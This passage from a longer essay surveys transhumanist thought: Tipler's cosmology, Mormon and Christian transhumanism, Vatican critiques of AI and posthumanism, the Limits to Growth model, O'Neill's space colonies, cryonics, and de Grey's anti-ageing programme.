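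In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that distant exploding stars were fainter than expected, and so farther away. They concluded that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If this continues, there will be no collapse to supply energy, and most galaxies will move out of reach forever. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in 2000 that any civilization in such a universe could collect only a finite amount of energy and think only a finite number of thoughts.

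Tipler replied in *The Physics of Christianity* (2007) that future beings could stop the acceleration by annihilating matter. He held that the laws of physics require a collapse, so somebody must bring it about, but few physicists accept either claim. His other predictions have been no more successful. Before the Higgs boson was discovered, he forecast that its mass would be about 220 gigaelectronvolts, but physicists measured it at about 125 in 2012. Astronomers have found hints in recent galaxy surveys that the acceleration may be weakening, but weaker acceleration alone would not make the universe collapse.

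### Believers who became transhumanists

Some religious people have accepted transhumanism. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, is independent of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, but its members draw on Mormon teaching. Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, preached in 1844 that God had once been as people are now and that people could become gods. The association's members expect technology to help people do this.

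Lincoln Cannon, one of the association's founders, developed the New God Argument. It starts from trust that humanity will survive until its descendants become superhuman. Cannon reasons that superhuman beings would have so much destructive power that they would probably have destroyed themselves unless they were also more compassionate than we are. If they go on to create many worlds like their own past, the created worlds will outnumber the original, so ours is probably created. He concludes that anyone who trusts in humanity's future should also believe in a compassionate creator.

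Cannon's argument gives a transhumanist a reason to take God seriously, but each step is open to doubt. A civilization might survive through strict policing rather than compassion. The argument also does not explain why compassionate beings, who would know suffering from their own past, would create a world with so much of it.

The Christian Transhumanist Association, founded in 2014, makes a more modest claim. Its members believe that God is renewing creation and that Christ calls people to help, including by using science against disease and death. They can cite the hospitals Christians have run for centuries as a precedent, though hospitals treat patients without trying to make them more than human.

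Terasem, which the American entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt and her wife Bina started in the early 2000s, teaches that death is optional and that God is technological. Its followers can also belong to another religion. They save photographs, videos, letters and answers to questions in "mindfiles", from which they hope future software will reconstruct their personalities. In 2010 a company modelled a talking robot head on Bina Rothblatt that drew on hours of her recorded memories. The robot can repeat her stories, but the recordings don't contain enough information to distinguish her mind from many others that could have produced them.

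Not all religious transhumanists claim that technology will soon resurrect the dead. One of them, replying to Richard Jones on the blog Soft Machines, said that such technology was not in sight but might be compatible with science in the far future. He said that people like him make plans, not predictions, and he saw nothing wrong with wishful thinking, since it keeps a swimmer going when he can hardly see the shore. Jones had criticized wishful thinking because it leads people to misjudge evidence, which could also put the swimmer in danger.

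### Theological objections

The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters distinguishes a future that grows out of the present from one that God brings. In his view, transhumanists can hope only for the first, and they forget that more intelligent people will still be able to sin. The International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, made a similar distinction. It held that going beyond the human properly means what Dante meant when he coined a verb for it, a change that God's grace brings about, and it contrasted this with the results of "human techniques". A Christian transhumanist could reply that God also heals people through doctors, so grace and technique need not compete. The commission might accept this for medicine, but it called the hope of earthly immortality "both naive and arrogant".

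The year before, the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education had raised a different objection. They wrote in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) that transhumanists and posthumanists share "a fundamentally negative perception of human corporality", because they treat the body as an obstacle. Catholics hold that body and soul form a single nature, so a person without a body would be incomplete. The commission connected this objection with what Pope Francis had called "neo-Gnosticism", the wish for salvation from the body, the community and history. The charge fits Terasem's mindfiles and Tipler's simulations well but research on ageing poorly, because wanting eighty more years in a healthy body does not obviously imply a negative view of the body.

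The commission also objected that transhumanists usually see religion as fatalistic and an obstacle to research. This is true of many transhumanists, but not of the Mormon and Christian associations. The commission's argument that history cannot reach fulfilment "without justice for the victims" is harder to answer. Malthus had similarly complained that earthly immortality would leave out the dead. Fedorov and Tipler tried to answer this objection, though neither had a method that works.

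The two dicasteries supported scientific research but warned against looking to artificial intelligence for the meaning of life. They called it idolatry to put a human product in God's place, and added that "it is not AI that is ultimately deified and worshipped, but humanity itself". They thought AI might be more seductive than the idols in the Bible, which have mouths but cannot speak.

Shanahan and Singler (2024) give an example of what such a machine can produce in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*. Shanahan prompted the chatbot Claude 3 Opus to play a computer with mythical powers, then invoked Maitreya, the future Buddha many Buddhists expect. The chatbot announced that Maitreya had arrived and proposed to create "a Pure Land on Earth". Shanahan had steered it towards the theme, so the exchange is weak evidence of what it would do unprompted. He and Singler traced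 its imagery to scriptures, new religions, science fiction and online communities, which supports the dicasteries' description of AI as a "pale reflection of humanity".

The dicasteries also held that even a future AGI that seemed truly intelligent would only perform the functions of a mind. This view rests on their account of the soul, so nothing an AI does could prove it wrong. They agreed that the risk to humanity's survival "demands serious attention", but considered misuse by malicious people more pressing.

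Pope Leo XIV then made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, which has more authority than either earlier document. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compares his focus on AI with the priority that Francis gave to climate change. Leo presented the encyclical at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Claude's developer Anthropic, attended.

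## The limits to growth and the plan for space colonies

Teilhard welcomed the crowding of people onto a round planet. By 1970 many scientists feared it, because the world's population was doubling every 33 years and its industrial output every ten. In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a computer model to argue that this growth would end within a century, probably in collapse. Critics answered that people would find more of whatever ran short, or do without it. In 1974 the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed building colonies in space to escape these limits.

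### How World3 works

A team led by Dennis Meadows presented its model, World3, in the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*. The club was a group of businessmen, scientists and officials who worried about the long-term future. World3 follows five quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, industrial capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution.

Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories make more machines for building factories. Population and capital grow exponentially as long as births exceed deaths and investment exceeds the wearing out of machines. Industry also supplies farms with tractors and fertilizer, but it uses up resources and causes pollution, which reduces harvests and shortens lives.

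The standard run assumes no great change in values or policy, and it ends in collapse because mining takes up more and more capital. Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital, 5 of them in mines and wells. The other 95 make about 32 units of goods a year. A quarter of these goods, 8 units, are new machines and buildings, and 7 units of old ones wear out, so industry grows. Once the rich ores are gone, the mines and wells need 50 units. The remaining 50 make about 17 units of goods a year, including only 4 units of new machines and buildings, while 7 units still wear out. Industry now shrinks every year, and so do the farms and hospitals that depend on it. Population keeps rising for a time, because so many young people are already alive, and then falls as deaths increase.

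When the team doubled the resources, growth lasted a little longer, until pollution stopped it. When they added heavy recycling and cut pollution per unit of output by three quarters, farmland ran out. Doubling crop yields and adding perfect birth control led to three crises at once, still before 2100. They avoided collapse only by also deliberately halting the growth of population and capital. Meadows and his colleagues insisted that these runs were not predictions, but they also wrote that, without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest".

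### How long a reserve lasts

*The Limits to Growth* bases its warning about mineral reserves on a short calculation. Let *s* be the number of years a reserve would last at today's rate of use, and let use grow at a rate *r*. If use starts at one unit a year, total use over *t* years is (eʳᵗ − 1)/*r*. The reserve runs out when this equals *s*, so *t* = ln(1 + *rs*)/*r*.

The known chromium of 1970 would have lasted 420 years at constant use. But use was growing by 2.6 per cent a year, so *rs* was 10.92 and the reserve would last ln(11.92)/0.026, or 95 years. With five times as much chromium, *rs* would be 54.6 and the reserve would last 154 years, only 59 years longer. At this growth rate, a fivefold increase can never add more than ln 5/0.026, or 62 years, however large the original reserve.

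The formula is correct, but its inputs are less certain. A reserve includes only the ore that companies have found and can mine at a profit, and they have little reason to look for ore they won't need for decades. According to the formula, copper would last 21 years from 1970, or 48 years, until 2018, with five times the known reserves. Since 1970 miners have extracted more than twice the reserves known then, and today's reserves are about three times as large. Copper use also grew at only about half the assumed rate.

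### The optimists' reply

A group at the University of Sussex published *Models of Doom* in 1973. The economist Christopher Freeman, a member of the group, called World3 "Malthus with a computer". The MIT team had let growth continue year after year but had mostly added improvements in technology as single steps, such as one doubling of yields. The Sussex group found that if discovery, recycling and pollution control improved by a per cent or two every year, the collapse came later or did not happen. Steady improvement has a similar effect in the chromium example. If manufacturers need 2 per cent less chromium each year for the same output, use grows by only 0.6 per cent a year, so the original reserve lasts ln(3.52)/0.006, or 210 years.

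But the improvements would have to continue, and the MIT team expected each to cost more than the last. Between 1951 and 1966, farmers had increased their yearly spending on nitrate fertilizer by 146 per cent to raise food production by 34 per cent.

Herman Kahn, the best-known optimist, had been a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. There he wrote scenarios of how a nuclear war might unfold. His colleagues Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method, in which experts make forecasts anonymously, see the group's answers and revise their own. Techniques like these became the basis of futures studies, which soon had its own institutes and journals. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright consulted judges in 2002, who found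 that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, though about four fifths of those in computing and communications had.

In *The Next 200 Years* (1976), Kahn and two colleagues expected 15 billion people by 2176, with an average income of 20,000 dollars at 1975 prices. They thought growth would slow because richer people want fewer children and, eventually, fewer additional goods. So far women have had fewer children, as they expected, which is the main reason population growth has fallen from about 2 per cent a year to below 1 per cent. Meadows and his colleagues had expected around 7 billion people by 2000, but there were 6.1 billion.

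In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose 200 dollars' worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, rose over ten years, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, they would. The world's population grew by some 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for 576.07 dollars. But Katherine Kiel and her colleagues calculated in 2010 that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most ten-year periods since 1900.

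Metal prices are also a poor guide to pollution. A shortage of copper raises its price and so rewards anyone who finds more, but nobody earns anything by keeping carbon dioxide out of the air unless a government arranges it.

### Fifty years of data

In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner compared World3 with thirty years of data and found that the standard run fitted best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used a later version of the model and found a closer match with two other scenarios, one that assumes twice the resources and ends in a pollution crisis, and one that assumes extraordinary technical progress and ends in a moderate decline. She explained in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) that for several variables the scenarios separate clearly only after 2020, so the data could not yet show which of the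 two the world was following. The good fit is therefore also weak evidence of a coming collapse. Anyone who had extended the trends of 1970 would also have forecast more people and more industry.

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted the model's settings to match recent data more closely. In their new run, industrial output has already peaked, and a collapse caused by resource depletion begins between 2024 and 2030. The average error fell by 18 per cent, but the new run fits the resource data slightly worse than the standard run does, even though resource depletion causes the collapse. The program also set the labour force at 102 per cent of the working-age population, which is impossible.

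Industrial output has not turned down so far. In *Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1*, a data brief from the International Monetary Fund, Gweder and Silungwe (2026) report that world industrial output rose by 0.5 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, after a pickup in the previous quarter. Nebel and colleagues had warned that the timing of the peak was unreliable and that the model's equations probably would not hold after it. Given both warnings, it is hard to say which observation before 2030 would count against their projection.

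Defenders of the model stress that most of its runs end in collapse under varied assumptions. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) reports this argument but doubts the long-term predictions of such models. The runs all use nearly the same equations, however, so they would share any mistake in them. The essay *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom* suggests that the book has survived more as a moral narrative about limits than as a forecast.

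### O'Neill's colonies

O'Neill took exponential growth as seriously as the MIT team did, but he argued that it could continue beyond Earth. In 1969 he had set his first-year physics students some calculations about living in space, and the results were more favorable than he expected. He received rejections for two years before *Physics Today* accepted his article, according to Ad Astra (2018), a space advocates' magazine.

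In *The Colonization of Space*, O'Neill (1974) proposed pairs of cylinders about four miles across. Inside, strips of land would alternate with windows, and mirrors would reflect sunlight in. The design developed Bernal's idea of a hollow globe, but the cylinders would spin to replace gravity. The first colony, which would be much smaller, would house 10,000 people by 1988 and weigh 500,000 tons. O'Neill estimated that it would cost 30.7 billion dollars, slightly less than the Apollo programme.

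That price depended on taking 98 per cent of the material from the Moon. Lifting a kilogram from there takes less than a twentieth of the energy needed from Earth, because the Moon's gravity is weaker. O'Neill designed an electric track that would use magnets to launch a nine-kilogram load every second at the Moon's escape speed. At the accelerations he gave, the track would be about ten kilometres long. Workers in space would collect the loads and turn them into metal, glass, soil and oxygen.

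To pay for this, the colonists would need something to sell. The engineer Peter Glaser had suggested in 1968 that satellites could collect sunlight and beam the energy to Earth as microwaves. O'Neill (1976) wrote in *The Futurist* that the colonists could pay off their debt by building such power stations from lunar material.

A colony makes gravity by spinning, because the floor has to keep pushing people inward to hold them on a circular path. At radius *R*, with one turn every *T* seconds, the floor pushes with an acceleration of 4π²*R*/*T*². Setting this equal to Earth's gravity, *g*, gives *T* = 2π√(*R*/*g*). O'Neill's large cylinders, with a radius of 3,200 metres, would turn once in 114 seconds. His first colony, with a radius of 100 metres, would have to turn about three times a minute, which is fast enough to make many people sick.

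A ten-week NASA study in the summer of 1975 therefore allowed one turn a minute. At that rate the radius comes to about 894 metres, and the group designed a wheel-shaped tube, or torus, roughly 1.8 kilometres across for 10,000 people. To shield it from cosmic rays, they added about ten million tonnes of lunar rubble, twenty times the mass of O'Neill's entire first colony. They estimated the cost at about 190 billion dollars.

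O'Neill calculated that the asteroids could supply enough material for 20,000 times the population of his day. At the growth rate of that time, just under 2 per cent a year, people would use it all in 500 years. He thought the moons of the outer planets would provide another 500, but at the same growth rate they would last only about 330. Another 500 years would require 20,000 times as much material as the asteroids hold, and the moons have only about 650 times the volume he gave for the asteroids. Space colonies would postpone the limit for a long time without removing it, and O'Neill hoped that population growth would slow long before then.

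### The L5 Society

Keith and Carolyn Henson founded the L5 Society in Tucson in 1975. They named it after one of the points in the Moon's orbit where a colony could stay in place with little effort, and promised that it would disband at a mass meeting there. Eric Drexler, later known for his ideas about nanotechnology, was an early member. The wider movement soon had some political influence. Physics Today (1978) reports that a telephone campaign helped persuade the House of Representatives to restore money for a Jupiter probe, and that California's governor, Jerry Brown, had come to see space as probably the only way to reconcile economic growth with conservation.

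The society won its best-known victory against the Moon Agreement, which the United Nations adopted in 1979. The treaty calls the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and provides for an international regime to govern mining. O'Neill's plan depended on lunar mines, and members feared that no company would invest in them on those terms. They hired a lawyer, Leigh Ratiner, to lobby in Washington, and wrote to senators. The United States never signed, and fewer than twenty states are parties today. The society deserves only part of the credit, because the Reagan administration also opposed international control of mining and rejected similar rules for the seabed. In 1987 the society merged with the National Space Institute, which Wernher von Braun had helped to found, to form the National Space Society.

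### What failed and what survived

O'Neill had relied on NASA's forecasts for the Space Shuttle. In 1977 he quoted a price of 10 million dollars a launch, but by 1985 one accounting put the full cost at 180 million, according to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG). For a full load of about 29.5 tonnes to low orbit, those figures work out to roughly 340 and 6,100 dollars a kilogram. Funding for research on solar power satellites also disappeared when energy prices dropped in the early 1980s.

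Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, supported the plan. His Point Foundation gave a small grant for O'Neill's first conference, and in 1975 he opened a long debate about the plan in his magazine, *CoEvolution Quarterly*. Many of his contributors were appalled. The farmer and writer Wendell Berry saw the plan as the old faith in endless expansion, with a new frontier as an excuse not to look after the land people already had. The inventor Steve Baer expected the colonies to look like "acres of air-conditioned Greyhound bus interior". Meadows thought the Earth's problems called for different values and institutions, which moving factories into orbit would not produce.

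Paul and Anne Ehrlich were more sympathetic but pointed out that no ecologist knew how to build a large, stable ecosystem. Later experience supports their point. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona, for two years. Microbes in the rich soil used up so much oxygen that the managers had to pump in more.

Launch costs are no longer the main obstacle. O'Neill budgeted $425 a pound for freight to the first colony, roughly $7,000 a kilogram in today's money, and the reusable rockets of Elon Musk's SpaceX have brought prices close to that. But nobody has yet mined the Moon, refined metal there or kept a closed colony running. Musk has long favoured a city on Mars, whereas O'Neill thought it was a mistake to look only to planets for new homes.

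Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, studied at Princeton while O'Neill taught there. In 2019 he presented cylinders like O'Neill's as the long-term goal of his rocket company, Blue Origin, with a trillion people living across the solar system and heavy industry moved off the Earth. He argued that if energy use keeps growing by 3 per cent a year, people will have to cover the Earth with solar cells within about two centuries. His arithmetic is roughly right. Two hundred years of such growth would multiply today's 20 terawatts by about 370, to 7,400 terawatts, which is close to what present-day cells could produce if they covered all the dry land. But people may not want that much energy, since the average American now uses less than in the 1970s.

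## Cryonics and the campaign against death

Keith Henson, who co-founded the L5 Society, and Eric Drexler, an early member, also took up cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have just died in the hope that later doctors can revive them. Robert Ettinger, a Michigan physics teacher, had made the case for it in *The Prospect of Immortality*, which he printed privately in 1962 and Doubleday published in 1964. Fedorov had wanted science to raise all the dead, but Ettinger's proposal offered a chance only to people frozen soon after death. More than five hundred people are now in storage, and nobody has revived any of them.

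### Ettinger's argument

Ettinger got the idea from a 1931 magazine story about a professor whose frozen body orbits the Earth. Evan Cooper privately published a similar book in 1962 and soon started the first cryonics organization, according to Biostasis' *Ev Cooper's cryonics classic published online*.

In a passage quoted in bheater's *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?*, Ettinger claimed to reach his conclusion by "joining one established fact to one reasonable assumption". The fact was that extreme cold can preserve a dead body indefinitely, and the assumption was that medicine would eventually repair almost any damage, including damage from freezing. He also thought death usually happens by degrees. A stopped heart was once final, but doctors now routinely restart hearts, so calling someone dead partly means that the doctors present can't help.

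The physicist Gerald Feinberg (1966) supplied figures for the first step in *Physics Today*. Cooling from temperature *T*₁ to *T*₂ multiplies the rate of a chemical reaction by exp(−(*E*/*R*)(1/*T*₂ − 1/*T*₁)), where *E* is the energy needed to start the reaction and *R* is the gas constant. For a fairly low *E* of 10 kilocalories per mole, Feinberg put the factor at about 10⁻²⁰ when a body cools from 310 to 80 kelvin, close to the temperature of liquid nitrogen. A body kept at that temperature for a thousand years would decay less than a warm body does in a millionth of a second. At 190 kelvin, roughly the temperature of dry ice, the exponent is about −10, so a body would decay as much in a year as a warm one does in about half an hour.

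The second step, Ettinger's confidence that medicine could repair almost anything, is much weaker. Malthus had already objected to concluding that there is no limit because nobody can locate it, and Ettinger makes the same mistake. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed that molecule-sized machines could repair frozen cells one by one, but nobody has built them.

The jacket of the 1965 British edition of Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality* presented his conclusion as an undeniable fact: a frozen body "stands a better chance of being revived than one rotting in the ground". That is a very low standard, and whether freezing is worth its price depends on how likely revival is.

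### What the bet is worth

The Cryonics Society, an advocacy group, credits Ettinger with a cryonic version of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is much larger than the stake. Someone who pays to be frozen may gain centuries of life if revived, and is otherwise as dead as someone who was buried. In expected-value terms, signing up makes sense if *pV* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of revival, *V* the value of the life regained and *C* the cost.

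Several things must all go right, so *p* is the product of their probabilities. Suppose the chance is 0.5 that a team reaches the patient quickly and does its work well, 0.25 that the preserved brain still holds whatever made up the person, 0.5 that somebody keeps it cold for long enough, 0.4 that repair ever becomes possible, and 0.5 that people who can do it choose to. Then *p* is 0.0125, or one in eighty. Only the second number has even a survey to support it. The Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* (2026) reports that Monash University researchers asked more than 330 American physicians for a similar probability, and the median answer was 25.5 per cent.

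The Alcor Life Extension Foundation in Arizona, the largest provider by revenue, charges about $80,000 to preserve a head and $220,000 for a whole body, plus dues of at least $100 a month, according to Observer's *The Executive Who Sells Cryonics to the Ultra-Wealthy Chasing Immortality* (2026). A head and thirty years of dues cost $116,000. At one chance in eighty, this is worth paying if the regained life is worth more than $9.3 million. American regulators value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million, so the bet looks just about reasonable. But nobody knows enough to rule out that each of the five guesses is twice too high, in which case *p* would fall by a factor of 32 and the life would have to be worth almost $300 million.

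The wager also ignores that the money could have gone to the patient's children or to medical care while the patient was alive, and that the future might be a terrible place to wake up, in which case *V* is negative. A philosophical objection is that the same reasoning would support many religions, because a large enough prize can justify any expense, however unlikely the prize. In *Rationality, Cryonics and Pascal's Wager*, a cryonicist admits to worrying about having chosen the conclusion first and the reasons afterwards. The best reply to the objection is that the chance isn't tiny, so the dispute again depends on the five numbers.

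Other critics say that no one should sell a service that hasn't been shown to work. In *Debates about Cryonics with Skeptics*, Best answers by asking whether a surgeon commits fraud by offering a dying patient an expensive operation with a 5 to 10 per cent chance of success. The surgeon doesn't if the odds come from earlier operations, but cryonics has no successful cases from which to calculate odds.

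### How a patient is preserved

Ordinary freezing wrecks tissue because ice forms between the cells, draws water out of them and crushes them. Modern providers therefore try to vitrify the body. They replace enough of its water with cryoprotectants, a kind of antifreeze, for the remaining fluid to thicken as it cools and harden into a glass without forming crystals.

L. Stephen Coles, a researcher on ageing at UCLA, died of pancreatic cancer in December 2014 in a hospice near Alcor. *A Controversial Cryonics Procedure Could Finally Make Immortality Possible* (tuzarapost, 2026) describes what followed. After a doctor pronounced him dead, a team restarted his circulation and breathing with a machine, injected drugs to stop clotting, cooled him in an ice bath and replaced his blood with a solution made for transplant organs. At Alcor, surgeons cut off his head at the sixth neck vertebra and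 pumped cryoprotectants through it, and a pathologist removed the brain. He had died at about ten in the morning, and by dinnertime his brain was in a vessel set to −140 °C.

Most patients are stored in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, in large vacuum flasks that need topping up but no electricity. This is dependable, but vitrified tissues shrink at different rates as they cool, and crack. Cryonicists learned about this from their own patients, and *Postmortem Examination of Three Cryonic Suspension Patients* discusses the fractures. Storage near −140 °C should reduce the cracking. According to the Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* of September 2026, the European Biostasis Foundation in Switzerland received a vessel in August that the German cryonics company Tomorrow.bio calls the first for storage at this temperature large enough to hold a whole body. The vessel was still being tested at the time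 of the report.

Getting the antifreeze to every cell is also difficult. High concentrations are poisonous, and the solution can reach cells only through the blood vessels. Fight Aging!'s *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics* reports that in Alcor's recent experiments, about 40 per cent of pig kidneys vitrified very well and the rest formed small crystals in the innermost part. A whole person who has died slowly of an illness must be harder to perfuse than a kidney from a healthy pig.

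### Information-theoretic death

Supporters argue that the usual tests of death measure the wrong thing, though they don't claim that a patient preserved in this way is alive. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed that people are dead only when the structures that hold their memory and personality are so badly damaged that nobody could ever work out their original form, whatever the technology. He called this information-theoretic death. Someone could piece together a book torn into strips, but not one burned to ashes and stirred. If Merkle is right, doctors pronounce many people dead before they have died.

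In 1989 Thomas Donaldson, a cryonicist with a brain tumour, petitioned the California courts to let doctors hasten his death. He wanted Alcor to freeze his brain before the tumour destroyed more of it, but the courts refused his request.

The criterion is clear in principle, but nobody can apply it to an actual brain, because nobody knows exactly how brains store memories or what later technology could recover. The neuroscientist Michael Hendricks criticized it in 2015, arguing that even a perfectly preserved structure would not capture the electrical and chemical processes that make up a mind. Some evidence goes against the strongest form of his claim. Patients whose brains fall electrically silent during surgery at very low temperatures wake up as themselves. Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco also reported in 2015 that roundworms still recognized a smell they had learned before freezing,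 though these worms have only 302 neurons and survived the freezing.

The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth started the Brain Preservation Foundation, which offered prizes totaling about $100,000 for preserving the wiring of an entire brain. Robert McIntyre and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy won with a rabbit's brain in 2016, and McIntyre's company Nectome won with a pig's in 2018. They first pumped in glutaraldehyde, a fixative that locks proteins in place within minutes, and then added a cryoprotectant slowly enough to avoid shrinking the tissue. Judges examined samples from all over the brain under an electron microscope and found the connections between neurons intact and traceable.

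The prizes showed that chemistry can preserve the wiring of a large brain, but not that anyone can read a memory from it. The fixative also makes it practically impossible to revive the tissue, so the method suits people who hope to have a computer copy their minds, and a copy may not be the same person. The animals were healthy and under anaesthetic when the pumping began, unlike a patient whose heart has stopped. McIntyre accepted that the procedure would therefore have to start on a living patient, and said that using Nectome's service would feel "identical to physician-assisted suicide", as IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation* recounts. Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, paid a refundable $10,000 deposit in 2018.

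Results from 2026 bear more directly on cryonics as providers practise it. Fahy, a friend of Coles who works for the company that develops these preservation solutions, finally published his study of Coles's brain and called it "astonishingly well preserved". Other scientists had not yet reviewed the paper. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Gelecekte uyanma umuduyla insanları dondurdular* describes another study, in which a mouse's hippocampus, which is needed for memory, regained some of its functions after freezing and thawing. Recovered function is a better sign than any image, though this was only a small piece of a mouse's brain.

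### Bedford, Chatsworth and the survivors

James Bedford, a retired psychology professor, died in January 1967, and the Cryonics Society of California froze him. Its president, Robert Nelson, was a television repairman. His team injected a cryoprotectant and used chest compressions to circulate it. Bedford's son looked after the body at several places for two decades before handing it over to Alcor. *Dear Dr. Bedford* (Darwin, 1991), an open letter to Bedford, reports that the ice from 1967 had not melted when staff opened the container in 1991.

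Nelson's other patients did much worse. According to Alcor's historian, R. Michael Perry (1992), by 1969 Nelson had three bodies on dry ice at a mortuary and a fourth in a sealed capsule. He and the mortician cut the capsule open, spent most of a night fitting all four inside, and had it welded shut. In 1970 he lowered it into a vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, near Los Angeles. The relatives stopped paying, and Perry estimates that Nelson let the four thaw by about the end of 1971, without telling anyone. A second capsule, which held an eight-year-old girl among others, ran out of liquid nitrogen. In all, nine people thawed at Chatsworth. Some of the families sued and were awarded nearly a million dollars, but Nelson paid only legal fees.

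Of seventeen recorded freezings up to 1973, only Bedford's lasted. The calculation above assumed a one-half chance that storage would continue. At one in seventeen, the overall chance would drop from one in eighty to about one in 680. Perry thought later patients were far safer, and the record supports him. Most early failures happened because relatives who had promised to pay every year lost interest. Alcor, founded in 1972, now takes the money in advance, usually from life insurance, and puts a large share of it into trusts that pay for storage. This removes the most common cause of failure, but no trust has yet had to last as long as the patients may need.

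Cryobiologists, who study how cold affects living things, distanced themselves from cryonics. In 1982 the Society for Cryobiology changed its rules to let it refuse or expel anyone who promoted freezing the dead. Lepore (2010), in *The Iceman*, found that scientists generally expected a thawed corpse to be mush, and a repaired one to be at best a cadaver. Nobody has yet revived a whole adult mammal after storage in liquid nitrogen, but work on organs has gone better than such remarks suggest. Fahy reported in 2009 that a rabbit had lived on a kidney he had vitrified and rewarmed, and according to the University of Minnesota's *2026 The Future of Cryopreservation*, his laboratory repeated the success in 2023 with better results.

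Ettinger expected governments and businesses to rush into what he called the Freezer Era, but he ended up founding the Cryonics Institute himself, in Michigan in 1976. He became its 106th patient when he died in 2011 at the age of 92. In December 2024 the institute had 2,255 members and 264 human patients (Cryonics Institute, 2024). Alcor had 1,397 members and 189 patients at the end of 2021, and about 1,600 members and 250 patients by March 2026, according to Observer. Sixty years after Ettinger's book, the two main American organizations together have only about 3,900 members, on the latest of these counts. Price explains only part of the low membership, since the Cryonics Institute charges as little as $28,000.

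Alcor's chief executive, James Arrowood, now calls revival "the lottery ticket" and says he hopes to keep donated kidneys usable for longer. Perry, who had cared for Alcor's patients since 1987, died in April 2026 after a vehicle hit him, and his colleagues preserved his brain.

### The immortalists

Cryonics was meant as a stopgap for people who would die before science could prevent death. Others focused on preventing death in the first place. In *The Immortalist* (1969), the American novelist Alan Harrington (d. 1997) called death an imposition on the human race that people should no longer accept. He traced religion, war and the hunger for fame to the fear of dying, and proposed spending whatever it took to eliminate death.

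The writer F. M. Esfandiary, the son of an Iranian diplomat, changed his name to FM-2030 because he expected to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030 and thought people would no longer age by then. In *Up-Wingers* (1973) he dismissed left and right as quarrels about how to live within limits, and called for an "up" politics that would abolish them, beginning with death and confinement to one planet. He also wanted to do away with nations, marriage and inherited names. *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) included a test of how far readers had moved towards a posthuman condition. The signs included artificial body parts, constant travel and a lack of religious belief. Bostrom complained that nobody had properly explained why such traits should bring a person closer to being posthuman. FM-2030 died of pancreatic cancer in 2000, aged 69, and is cryopreserved at Alcor, which Max More of the Extropians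 later ran.

Timothy Leary, the psychologist who had promoted LSD, combined O'Neill's space colonies with two other goals in the slogan SMI²LE, which stood for space migration, intelligence increase and life extension. He arranged to be frozen but changed his mind shortly before he died in 1996. A rocket carried some of his ashes into orbit.

Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw's bestseller *Life Extension* (1982) offered something people could do at once, which was to take large daily doses of vitamins and other antioxidants. The advice rested on the theory that reactive molecules cause ageing and antioxidants neutralize them. The theory was respectable, but the pills did badly in trials. A 1994 study of 29,000 Finnish smokers found 18 per cent more lung cancer among those who took beta-carotene, one of the most popular antioxidants.

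### De Grey's plan to repair ageing

The English gerontologist Aubrey de Grey proposed to treat aging by periodically repairing the damage that the body's chemistry causes, much as a mechanic maintains an old car. He thought it was a mistake to tinker with the chemistry itself, because nobody understands it well enough. He listed seven kinds of damage: lost cells, cells that should die but don't, cancerous mutations, mutations in the mitochondria that power cells, waste inside cells, waste between cells, and stiffening of the material that holds cells together. He proposed a remedy for each, such as stem cells for lost cells. He set out the case in "The War on Aging", an essay in the Immortality Institute's anthology *The Scientific Conquest of Death* (LibrosEnRed, 2004).

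The treatments would not have to be perfect. Suppose a woman of sixty can expect twenty more years, and medicine adds *g* years to that expectation every year. Each year she uses up one year and gains *g*, so she lives another 20/(1 − *g*) years. If *g* is a half, she lives another forty. If *g* reaches one and never falls below it, her remaining time never runs out. De Grey called this rate longevity escape velocity. The arithmetic is sound, but a few decades at that rate would not guarantee that it continued. In the most successful countries, life expectancy at birth has risen by only about a quarter of a year per year.

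In 2005 twenty-eight biologists published a reply to de Grey in *EMBO Reports*, pointing out that none of his proposed treatments had ever lengthened the life of any animal. In 2016 a team at the Mayo Clinic tested one of these treatments by clearing worn-out cells from genetically altered mice, which then lived about a quarter longer. But in a human trial that ended in 2020, a drug meant to clear such cells from arthritic knees worked no better than a placebo.

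De Grey said in 2004 that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be sixty. He also thought that, with enough money, scientists could triple the remaining life of middle-aged mice within ten years. They did not, and he blamed a lack of funds. That excuse is weaker now, because very rich people have since invested an estimated five billion dollars in longevity, according to Observer.

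## The intelligence explosion from Good to Vinge

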